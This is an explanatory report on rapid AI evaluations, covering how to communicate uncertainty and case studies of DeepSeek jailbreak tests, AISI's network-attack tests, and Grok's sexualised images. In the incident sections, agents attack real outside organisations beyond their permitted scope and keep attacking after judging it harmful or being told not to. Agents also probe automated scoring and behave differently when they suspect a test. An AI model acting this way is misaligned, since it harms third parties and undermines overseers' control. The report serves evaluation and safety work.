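Putting the range next to the word reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41% and the median estimate for "very unlikely" to 17%, which is still too high. Letting readers open the table helped only a little, so a glossary at the back of a report is a poor substitute for numbers in the sentence.

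*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, in which the same pattern appeared. In all 25 samples, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding ranges helped. Even with the ranges, only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some people's views about the events may have influenced their answers.

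Budescu thinks the definitions are partly at fault, since they are more extreme than ordinary usage. He recommends basing them on how people normally use the words and always adding a range. A rapid evaluation team has no time to develop its own definitions, so it should rely on numbers and use words such as "likely" sparingly.

### Writing about uncertainty and risk

The safest format seems to be an estimate followed by a range, as in "19 in 100, plausibly 9 to 29". This format did not significantly reduce trust in the number in any of the five experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. A range without an estimate did reduce trust in the one experiment that tested it. The results for a plus-or-minus sign were mixed.

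Counts out of 100 are useful because they make clear what is being counted. Readers can easily mistake "19%" for "19% of voters", but "19 of every 100 answers" is harder to misread. This is only a practical suggestion, since neither group of researchers tested it. When the sample is very small, the team should give the actual count, because "25 in 100" would make 3 failures in 12 attempts sound like the result of a much larger test.

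The team should also separate the size of a risk from the strength of the evidence for it. A label such as "high risk" can mean that the harm would be terrible, that it happens often, or that the team is sure about it. Suppose a companion chatbot describes a method of suicide in one of 200 test conversations with a tester posing as a teenager. The team could write: "This could lead to a death. The chatbot gave this information once, so we know it can happen, but we have only a rough idea of how often."

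Whatever the team counts needs a definition on the same page. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a precise change in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the event's vagueness may have affected how people interpreted the probability. "Serious error" is similarly vague unless the team defines it.

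The main limit on a finding belongs next to the claim, preferably in the same sentence. "The tutor marked 4 of every 100 correct algebra answers as wrong" is better than a sentence about "correct answers" with a note about algebra on page 12. The limit is too far away if the first sentence, copied alone into an email, would mislead the recipient.

### Four common misreadings

The sentences in this table are invented, but each contains a phrase that people often misunderstand.

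| What a team might write | What a reader might think | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the symptom checker misses heart attacks." | It never misses them. | "The checker recognised all 60 heart attacks we described, but it could still miss up to about 5 in 100." |
| "The model can break into a company's network." | Anyone with the app can do this. | "With its safeguards off and special tools, the model broke into a practice network in 6 of 10 attempts. We did not test what ordinary customers can do with it." |
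| "The model has a 50% time horizon of two hours." | I can give it two hours of work and rely on the result. | "On software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, the model succeeds about half the time." |
| "The model scored 82% on office tasks." | It can do 82% of office jobs. | "The model completed 82 of the 100 office tasks we set. We did not measure how much of a real job it could do." |

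"No evidence" can mean either that a team looked hard and found nothing or that it barely looked. A better report includes how many cases the team tried and how large a problem it could have missed.

For a maximum-capability test, the sentence should mention who was using the model and with what help.

Time horizons are easy to misread because "two hours" sounds like a period of reliable work. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who doesn't know which third a task belongs to still has to check the work.

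In its January 2026 note, METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole test contains. The results also apply mainly to software work. In a follow-up study of tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a two-hour time horizon would shrink to between one and three minutes.

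The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% success level arbitrary and argues that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability. This is a fair criticism of using the graph to decide what to delegate, but a weaker one of the trend, because METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown in very similar ways. However, both come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent. In its March 2026 analysis, METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

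A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks its designers chose. According to METR's January note, benchmark developers mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If a model completes 82 of 100 tasks, and the designers then remove 50 easy ones that it always gets right, its score falls from 82% to 64%, although the model hasn't changed.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that when an AI agent scores 82% on a test, this doesn't mean it has 82% of the ability the test is supposed to measure, because nobody has established how to convert one into the other. The paper recommends admitting this instead of inventing a conversion.

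Real jobs also involve other people and unclear instructions, which most benchmarks leave out. Schwartz and Waters describe a workplace study in which generative AI added to employees' work, though an employer who had seen only benchmark scores might have expected it to free up time. The employees handled several AI tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties and found their work more fragmented.

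### The committee's summary

In the invented voting example, the evaluators now have results for all three assistants, here called A, B and C. After correction for grading errors, the estimated rates of serious error are 19% for A, 26% for B and 21% for C. The evaluators send the committee this page:

| | |
|---|---|
| Answer | Assistant A gives a seriously wrong answer to about one in five common questions about how to vote (19 in 100, plausibly 9 to 29). B and C had similar error rates, and our test was too small to rank the three. |
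| Decision | The committee agreed to support the rule on links to official guidance if any assistant made serious errors in more than 5 of every 100 answers. We estimate that all three do. |
| How sure we are | We are confident that all three are above 5 in 100. A had the lowest estimated rate, and even our most cautious range for it is 6 to 32. We are much less sure of the exact rates, because we used only 60 questions. |
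| What we tested | We asked the free version of each app 60 questions, five times each. A serious error could stop someone who followed the answer from casting a valid vote. One example is a registration deadline that is a week late. A program graded the 900 answers, and two former election officials checked 200. |
| What we did not test | Paid versions, other languages, whether voters act on wrong answers, or whether links to official guidance would prevent mistakes. |
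| What would change the answer | An update to the apps, or evidence that voters mostly ask easier questions than ours. We will repeat 20 questions every month and withdraw this page if the answers change noticeably. |

The page starts with A because it had the lowest estimated rate, so nobody can accuse the evaluators of picking the worst product. The page also leaves room for disagreement about the rule, because the evaluators found that the assistants make serious errors but didn't test whether a link would help. A member could accept every figure and still vote against the rule because she thinks few people would click the link.

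Other readers need a different first sentence:

| Reader | First sentence | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | "Assistant A gives a seriously wrong answer to about one in five common questions about how to vote (plausibly 9 to 29 in 100), which is above your committee's limit of 5 in 100." | She has to decide whether the result justifies a rule. |
| Regulator | "We estimate that 19% of answers from the free version of Assistant A contain an error that could stop someone from casting a valid vote (95% interval 9% to 29%, or 6% to 32% on our most cautious assumptions), and we have dated copies of all 300 answers." | He may have to defend the figure against the company's lawyers. |
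| Campaign group | "If you ask Assistant A a common question about how to vote, there is about a one-in-five chance (plausibly 9 to 29 in 100) that following its answer could cost you your vote." | Its supporters want to know how the problem affects them. |
| Journalist | "Assistant A gave seriously wrong advice about how to vote roughly one time in five in a test of 300 answers, although the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 29%." | An editor may cut everything after the first sentence. |

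The estimate and the main range stay the same in every version, because the companies will compare the versions. The campaign group can add a sentence calling for the rule, as long as it presents that sentence as its own opinion.

The evaluators should also offer the journalist a headline, such as "Chatbot gets about one in five voting answers seriously wrong, test finds". Otherwise an editor may write "One in five voters misled by AI" or "B is the worst chatbot for voting advice". The test didn't measure how many voters were misled, and it was too small to show which chatbot was worst.

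## Rapid evaluations by government institutes and independent investigators

Government institutes and specialist investigators sometimes work to deadlines as short as the voting committee's, but they have far more access and money. In 2025 and 2026 they tested models that had alarmed governments. They also had to explain within weeks why AI agents had attacked real people and companies during testing.

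### DeepSeek's safeguards

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. Eleven days later, the American networking company Cisco published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. Cisco's team worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to measure how often R1 would comply with harmful requests when they used an automated jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). The test cost less than $50 and used 50 requests drawn at random from a public collection called HarmBench. R1 complied with all of them.

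Fifty requests were enough to show that R1's safeguards failed most of the time against this attack, since the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100%. But they weren't enough to distinguish R1 from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which complied with 96% of the requests, only two fewer. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%. A legislator could conclude that R1 was much easier to misuse than o1-preview, but not that it was worse than every American model.

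America's CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models. It needed no help from DeepSeek, because it could download the models and run them on its own servers. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The safeguard results look much like Cisco's, but the two tests differed in several ways:

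| | Cisco, January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek version | The original R1 | R1-0528, an update from May 2025 |
| Test | 50 harmful requests with an automated jailbreak | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek's compliance rate | 100% | 94% |
| American models' compliance rate | From 26% (o1-preview) to 96% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 8% |

Cisco's quick result held up reasonably well. Eight months later, a better-resourced team found that a newer version of DeepSeek's model also complied with nearly all the harmful requests it was given. The fall from 100% to 94% is not evidence that DeepSeek improved its safeguards, because both the model version and the test changed.

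The comparison with American models is less stable. In January the gap ranged from 4 to 74 percentage points, depending on the American model, and in September it was 86. Much of that difference could come from the choice of models, since CAISI's comparison group included GPT-5 and other models that didn't exist in January. Neither test measured how often DeepSeek's own app gives harmful answers to people who aren't trying to get around its safeguards.

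Critics objected mainly to how American officials presented the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, an open-model developer, called the evaluation political. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and that people can run the models on their own computers without sending data to China.

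That is a good objection to Lutnick's conclusion but a weak one to the 94% figure. A high compliance rate is evidence of poor safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model spies on its users. Nor can CAISI be faulted for comparing an open model only with closed ones, because its four comparison models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. But a government that orders tests of a rival country's models has an obvious interest in the result. CAISI could reduce that suspicion by publishing the same tests for every major model, whichever country it comes from.

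Reports from 2026 focus more on Chinese models' capabilities than on their safeguards. Britain's AISI found that two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models. These results fit CAISI's earlier finding that DeepSeek was behind, though the gap seems to be shrinking. They don't show whether newer Chinese models have better safeguards, so anyone who quotes the 94% figure should name R1-0528.

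### Claude Mythos Preview and ten attempts at a network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. An outsider might have wondered how much of this was marketing. AISI published its own evaluation six days later, on 13 April.

The hardest part was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10.

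The samples were too small to show that the model had become twice as good. The 95% intervals, calculated with an exact method suited to samples of this size, run from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second, so any rate between 26% and 65% is plausible for both.

Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a significant difference, so comparing the versions directly is safer. If the versions were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these attempts are weak evidence for it. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

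The April result still showed that the model could complete the attack, since a single success is enough to show that. The result also mattered for security, even at the bottom of the interval. An attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody detects the earlier ones.

AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The 3-in-10 result also depends on how much computing power the model could use. AISI later showed that raising such limits changes a model's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

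Later tests supported the main finding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's network simulations. That is better evidence that the capability was real than ten more attempts with Mythos Preview would have been. By December, OpenAI's newer models were breaking into a hardened network as well.

It is harder to tell how much the test influenced policy. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the White House's move to rethink its hands-off approach to Anthropic's announcement that the model was too dangerous to release, not to AISI's evaluation. The White House arranged for developers to submit models to CAISI voluntarily and considered making government reviews mandatory, though it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use. Still, an independent result within a week was useful to any official deciding whether to believe the company.

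### AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. The models had internet access and ran without their developers' cybersecurity filters. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

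AISI had a week to answer three questions: what happened, how often, and why. It could read its own transcripts, which it searched with software and with expert reviewers. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of those runs involved its Mythos 5 model, so the results divide like this:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
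|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI made clear that the 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents. Most came from one agent pursuing a single plan, with each new step counted as another action. The total also depends on how AISI divided up the behaviour, since a different reviewer might have split the same transcript into 12 actions or 30. A newspaper report of "19 attacks" would therefore be misleading.

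Counting runs is better, but the 10 runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. If that material made them more likely to misbehave, several of the 10 runs may have had a common cause.

The overall rate of 8% is even less informative, because it depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3%. If it had run only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%. No user, company or government faces the mixture of models that AISI tested, so the 8% doesn't describe anyone's risk.

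The 21% for Mythos 5 is more meaningful, but it combines runs on two networks, some of them with a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, but it also found agents doing this when they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

AISI's caveats were mostly sound. It stressed that it had seen few events under unusual conditions, that its own choices had partly enabled them, and that it couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world. AISI said it had found no harm from the events, but that finding deserves more caution because victims don't always notice an attack. When Anthropic reviewed its own testing that summer, two of the affected organisations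 it managed to reach had not detected the activity, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the findings with less uncertainty than AISI had. He told The Indian Express that two models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions" and that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI had said its evidence about what the agent believed was mixed. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

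### What the follow-up changed

AISI returned to the question of whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the software maintainer for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and whether it would be within the rules.

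With about four or more additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). The instruction greatly reduced attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

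The result makes ignorance a less convincing explanation than it seemed in August. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have used motivated reasoning, finding bad arguments that its plan was acceptable. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

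This is hard to test in a simulation because a model that suspects the new evidence is fake is correct, which makes its decision to continue harder to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it realised it might be being tested.

In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. So the fact that only one run in July involved GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that the problem is limited to Anthropic's models.

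The August publication was right to leave open the question of what the agent believed. AISI needed nearly three more months, new experiments and Anthropic's cooperation to make progress on that question, and it was still investigating its own incident. It has shared transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR had already done similar work at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI asked outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

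OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days, then invited the investigators back twice:

| Visit | What it was for |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First examination of the data |
| 5–6 August | Clarifying how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and further experiments |
| 15–16 August | Examining a fuller set of transcripts, after METR had pointed out gaps |

The extra visits improved the findings considerably. After the first, the investigators still had questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, so they couldn't be sure how well it represented the incident. They had also mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a phase of a project, and they learned what it was only on the third visit. Anyone who has to publish after two days can expect a few mistakes like this, and should ask the company to check factual details while its staff are still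 available.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could spend about eight minutes on each transcript, and METR describes the transcripts as extremely long. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

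Errors by these AI analysts affect small categories more than large ones. If a program misclassified 5% of 70,000 messages, 3,500 would be in the wrong category. That would hardly change the count for a category with 40,000 messages, but it could make the count for a category with 1,000 meaningless. METR merged two categories that its program confused especially often, which made the result less detailed but more trustworthy. It also warned that the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

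Even so, the investigation corrected part of the public account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Forlini (2026) points out these narrow limits in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. She also notes that OpenAI's own account, published the same day, left out the prompt its researchers gave the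 agents. METR had not seen that account before publication and did not verify it.

The terms allowed METR to describe the scope and conditions of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

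OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh result might discourage companies from inviting outside evaluators. This influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but METR stands by its main conclusions.

This arguably doesn't meet the AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators to control the scope of their work and how they present it. METR also relies on good relations with the companies it studies. It has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and The Decoder reports that it works with AISI too.

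METR could reply that nobody else outside OpenAI would have seen the transcripts. It also published the facts a critic needs, including its own mixed motives, and when it complained about missing data, OpenAI supplied more. Readers can reasonably trust its account of what the agents did in the period it studied. They have much less reason to rely on it for why OpenAI's training produced such agents or whether the company's remedies will work, because those questions were outside the investigation's scope.

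According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require investigators to interview staff, run every model involved and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR sees narrower first investigations as a way to establish basic facts sooner, and the six days at OpenAI are best understood as one of these.

### Running a hurried test safely

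A team in a hurry is likely to reuse whatever setup worked last time, which was part of AISI's problem. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring was designed to protect its computers in general, not to watch an evaluation as it ran. The agents also had no specific instruction to stay away from outsiders, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need one.

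AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests for about two months after the incident, a long interruption for an organisation whose job is to test models before their release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, so it could resume most of the paused tests.

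Anthropic now imposes similar conditions on outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists continuous monitoring, isolated test environments with no internet access, and a check that each task is possible. Before the main test, the model must also look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision. In the same month as AISI's update, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices range from technical controls to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they include using independent external auditors and getting leaders' approval before starting or resuming a test.

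These precautions matter only when a system can act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. For a small team testing such a system, the following seems a reasonable minimum:

| When | Precaution | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Have a person complete the task by the intended route | Both AISI and OpenAI saw worse behaviour on tasks that were, or seemed, impossible |
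| Before the test | Download the tools the agent needs, then block the internet or allow only a short list of addresses | AISI had opened the internet so that agents could fetch tools |
| Before the test | Use invented people, test accounts and no real passwords or money | A mistake then affects nobody outside the team |
| Before the test | Have someone outside the team approve the setup for this particular model | A setup that was safe with last year's model may not be safe now |
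| During the test | Use software that stops the run if the agent tries to leave the permitted area, with a named person on call | AISI's agents began misbehaving on a Saturday, and the alert came on Tuesday |
| After the test | Keep a record of the settings used in every run | If a fault comes to light later, the team can find the affected runs |

A model tested without internet access may look less capable than it is, because it lacks its usual tools. The team can partly restore realism by copying websites and software into the test environment. Isolation can also fail, so monitoring is necessary as well. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they still reached Hugging Face. After the incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that detecting trouble once it had happened would not be enough.

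Every team should include an instruction to leave outsiders alone, which takes a minute to write. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to, so AISI (2026) is right that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

If there is no time to set this up, the team should choose a test in which the agent can't affect anything real. Järviniemi and colleagues did this by using software to generate the response to every action the model tried to take. Such a simulation may be less convincing to the model, and the team would have to limit its claim accordingly, but that is a much smaller problem than a test that attacks a stranger's software.

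## Rapid tests of public AI products by civil society and journalists

Charities, campaign groups and newsrooms can test any AI product that the public can use. They can open an account and ask questions, or collect what a chatbot posts in public. They don't have to negotiate access or show the developer a draft, but the developer can close their accounts or change the product during the test.

### Testing without a developer's permission

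Many companies' terms of service forbid scraping (collecting data from a website with software). In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because X had made its public data too hard for researchers to get. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker of researchers' applications to X in which no applicant had received direct access.

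X has since promised to provide free access through its programming interface and to let eligible researchers scrape public posts under its terms. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. A newspaper or small charity should find out whether it counts as an eligible researcher before relying on these promises.

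A company can also make testing harder. In 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without people's consent.

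Message limits can force testers to spread their questions over several days, and the product may change in the meantime. If testers repeat the first day's questions on the last day, they will see any large change.

Personalisation makes it harder to say which product the testers used. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, and it may behave differently in different countries. Britain's communications regulator says that the standalone app of the chatbot Grok now blocks pornographic images for people with British internet addresses (Ofcom, 2026). Testers in London and New York could therefore get different results from the same prompt on the same day, so they should record their location.

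### Two samples of Grok's images

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect them. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They got the number from a company that collects posts on X.

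AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) three days after collecting its data on 2 January. The report analysed 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. A Google Gemini model labelled whether each image contained a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. It found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images. A manual check of 100 images gave consistent results, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate error.

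The model also classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing somebody aged 18 or younger. When Bouchaud looked through these, he found 30, or 0.15% of all the images, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Reading the 2% as the share of sexualised images of children would therefore overstate it by a factor of about thirteen. A footnote in AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), warns against this reading.

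Bouchaud did not describe his images as a random sample and said his findings applied only to the data he had collected, so it would be wrong to extrapolate from them to everything Grok posted. CCDH's random sample could support an estimate of the total, but CCDH did not publish until 22 January.

### From a sample to a total

CCDH took 20,000 posts at random from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account made between 29 December and 8 January. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* reports that 101 of them contained photorealistic sexualised images that appeared to show children. To estimate the total, CCDH multiplied this count by the number of posts that each sampled post represents:

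101 × (4,621,335 / 20,000) = 101 × 231 = about 23,300.

The exact result is 23,338. The table adds Wilson confidence intervals to the counts in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Category | Found in the sample | Estimated total | 95% interval, from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
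| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,200 to 28,300 |

The estimate for all sexualised images is precise to about 1%, but the estimate for sexualised images of children could be off by around 20% because it depends on only 101 images. News reports said that Grok made a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. Given that margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from every 34 to every 49 seconds.

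CCDH's estimate would be too low if X had deleted some images before CCDH counted the posts. It also excludes images that people made privately in the Grok app, since nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

People repeating the figure soon left out some of these limits. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,338 is the middle of the range, so sampling error alone could put the true number near 19,000. CCDH had also not established that the images were illegal, and it could not tell whether the people in any of the 3 million images had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised.

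Within weeks of its analysis, AI Forensics published a policy brief that left out some of the original caveats. Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any reason, and at least a quarter of them asked for images. The brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images. It also states that 83% of requesters appeared male, although Bouchaud could judge this only for the roughly 30% with a face in their profile picture and the 27% with a recognisable first name.

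### Classification errors

Both groups used language models to sort the images, which may have added more error than sampling did. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really belong in the category) with recall (the share of images in the category that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

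Very different errors can produce the same F1 score of 95%. If precision and recall are both 95%, the false alarms and missed images cancel out, and the estimate that 65% of Grok's images were sexualised is right. If the program catches every sexualised image but its precision is only 90%, the true share is about 59%. If every image it flags is sexualised but it misses 10% of the sexualised images, the true share is about 72%. Assuming the score applies to this category, the total number of sexualised images could be from 2.7 to 3.3 million, a range about ten times as wide as the one from sampling.

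False alarms are a bigger danger for rare images. If the program had wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the other 19,899 images as sexualised images of children, these errors would have added about 100 false cases and doubled the estimate. CCDH avoided this by having people check all the images of children.

If the program flagged only 70% of such images, though, the true total would be about 33,000, well above the sampling range. Looking for the missed images at random is slow, because 1,000 unflagged images would contain only about two. Bouchaud searched more efficiently by using the program to select every image of someone who looked young, whatever they were wearing, and then examining all of those images himself. This catches cases where the program misclassified the clothing, but not those where it misclassified the age.

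### Why four analyses disagreed

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, also analysed Grok's images over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives her hourly count, and TechSpot gives her percentage.

| Analysis | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
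| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

The Times analysed 525,000 images, 26 times as many as CCDH. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only 0.13 percentage points, so the 24-point gap between the two results must come mostly from other differences, such as what each team counted and how its software sorted the images.

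Oh has the highest percentage but the lowest hourly count, about 6,700 images compared with the roughly 11,400 implied by CCDH's estimate. The day she chose may have been quieter than average, or she may have collected only some of the posts. A campaign group that combined her 85% with another team's total would get a number that no study supports.

Even so, a legislator could see from all four figures that Grok made such images more than occasionally. The lowest is 41%, and it covers only women.

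### What the company and regulators did

X and xAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond to the Times. When the news agency AFP asked xAI about CCDH's findings, it got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. But on 8 or 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, and in mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

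AI Forensics checked again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half. The drop is far too large to be due to sampling, but its cause is less certain. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the limit on free accounts and virtually all of them afterwards, so the restriction may have changed who was using Grok as well as what it would generate. X announced its new safeguards at about the same time as the second sample or just after it, so testers can't rely on announcements to date product changes.

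The changes were not a complete fix. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone app reportedly still undressed people. In February, Reuters found that Grok could still make sexualised images of people even when the prompt said they had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*.

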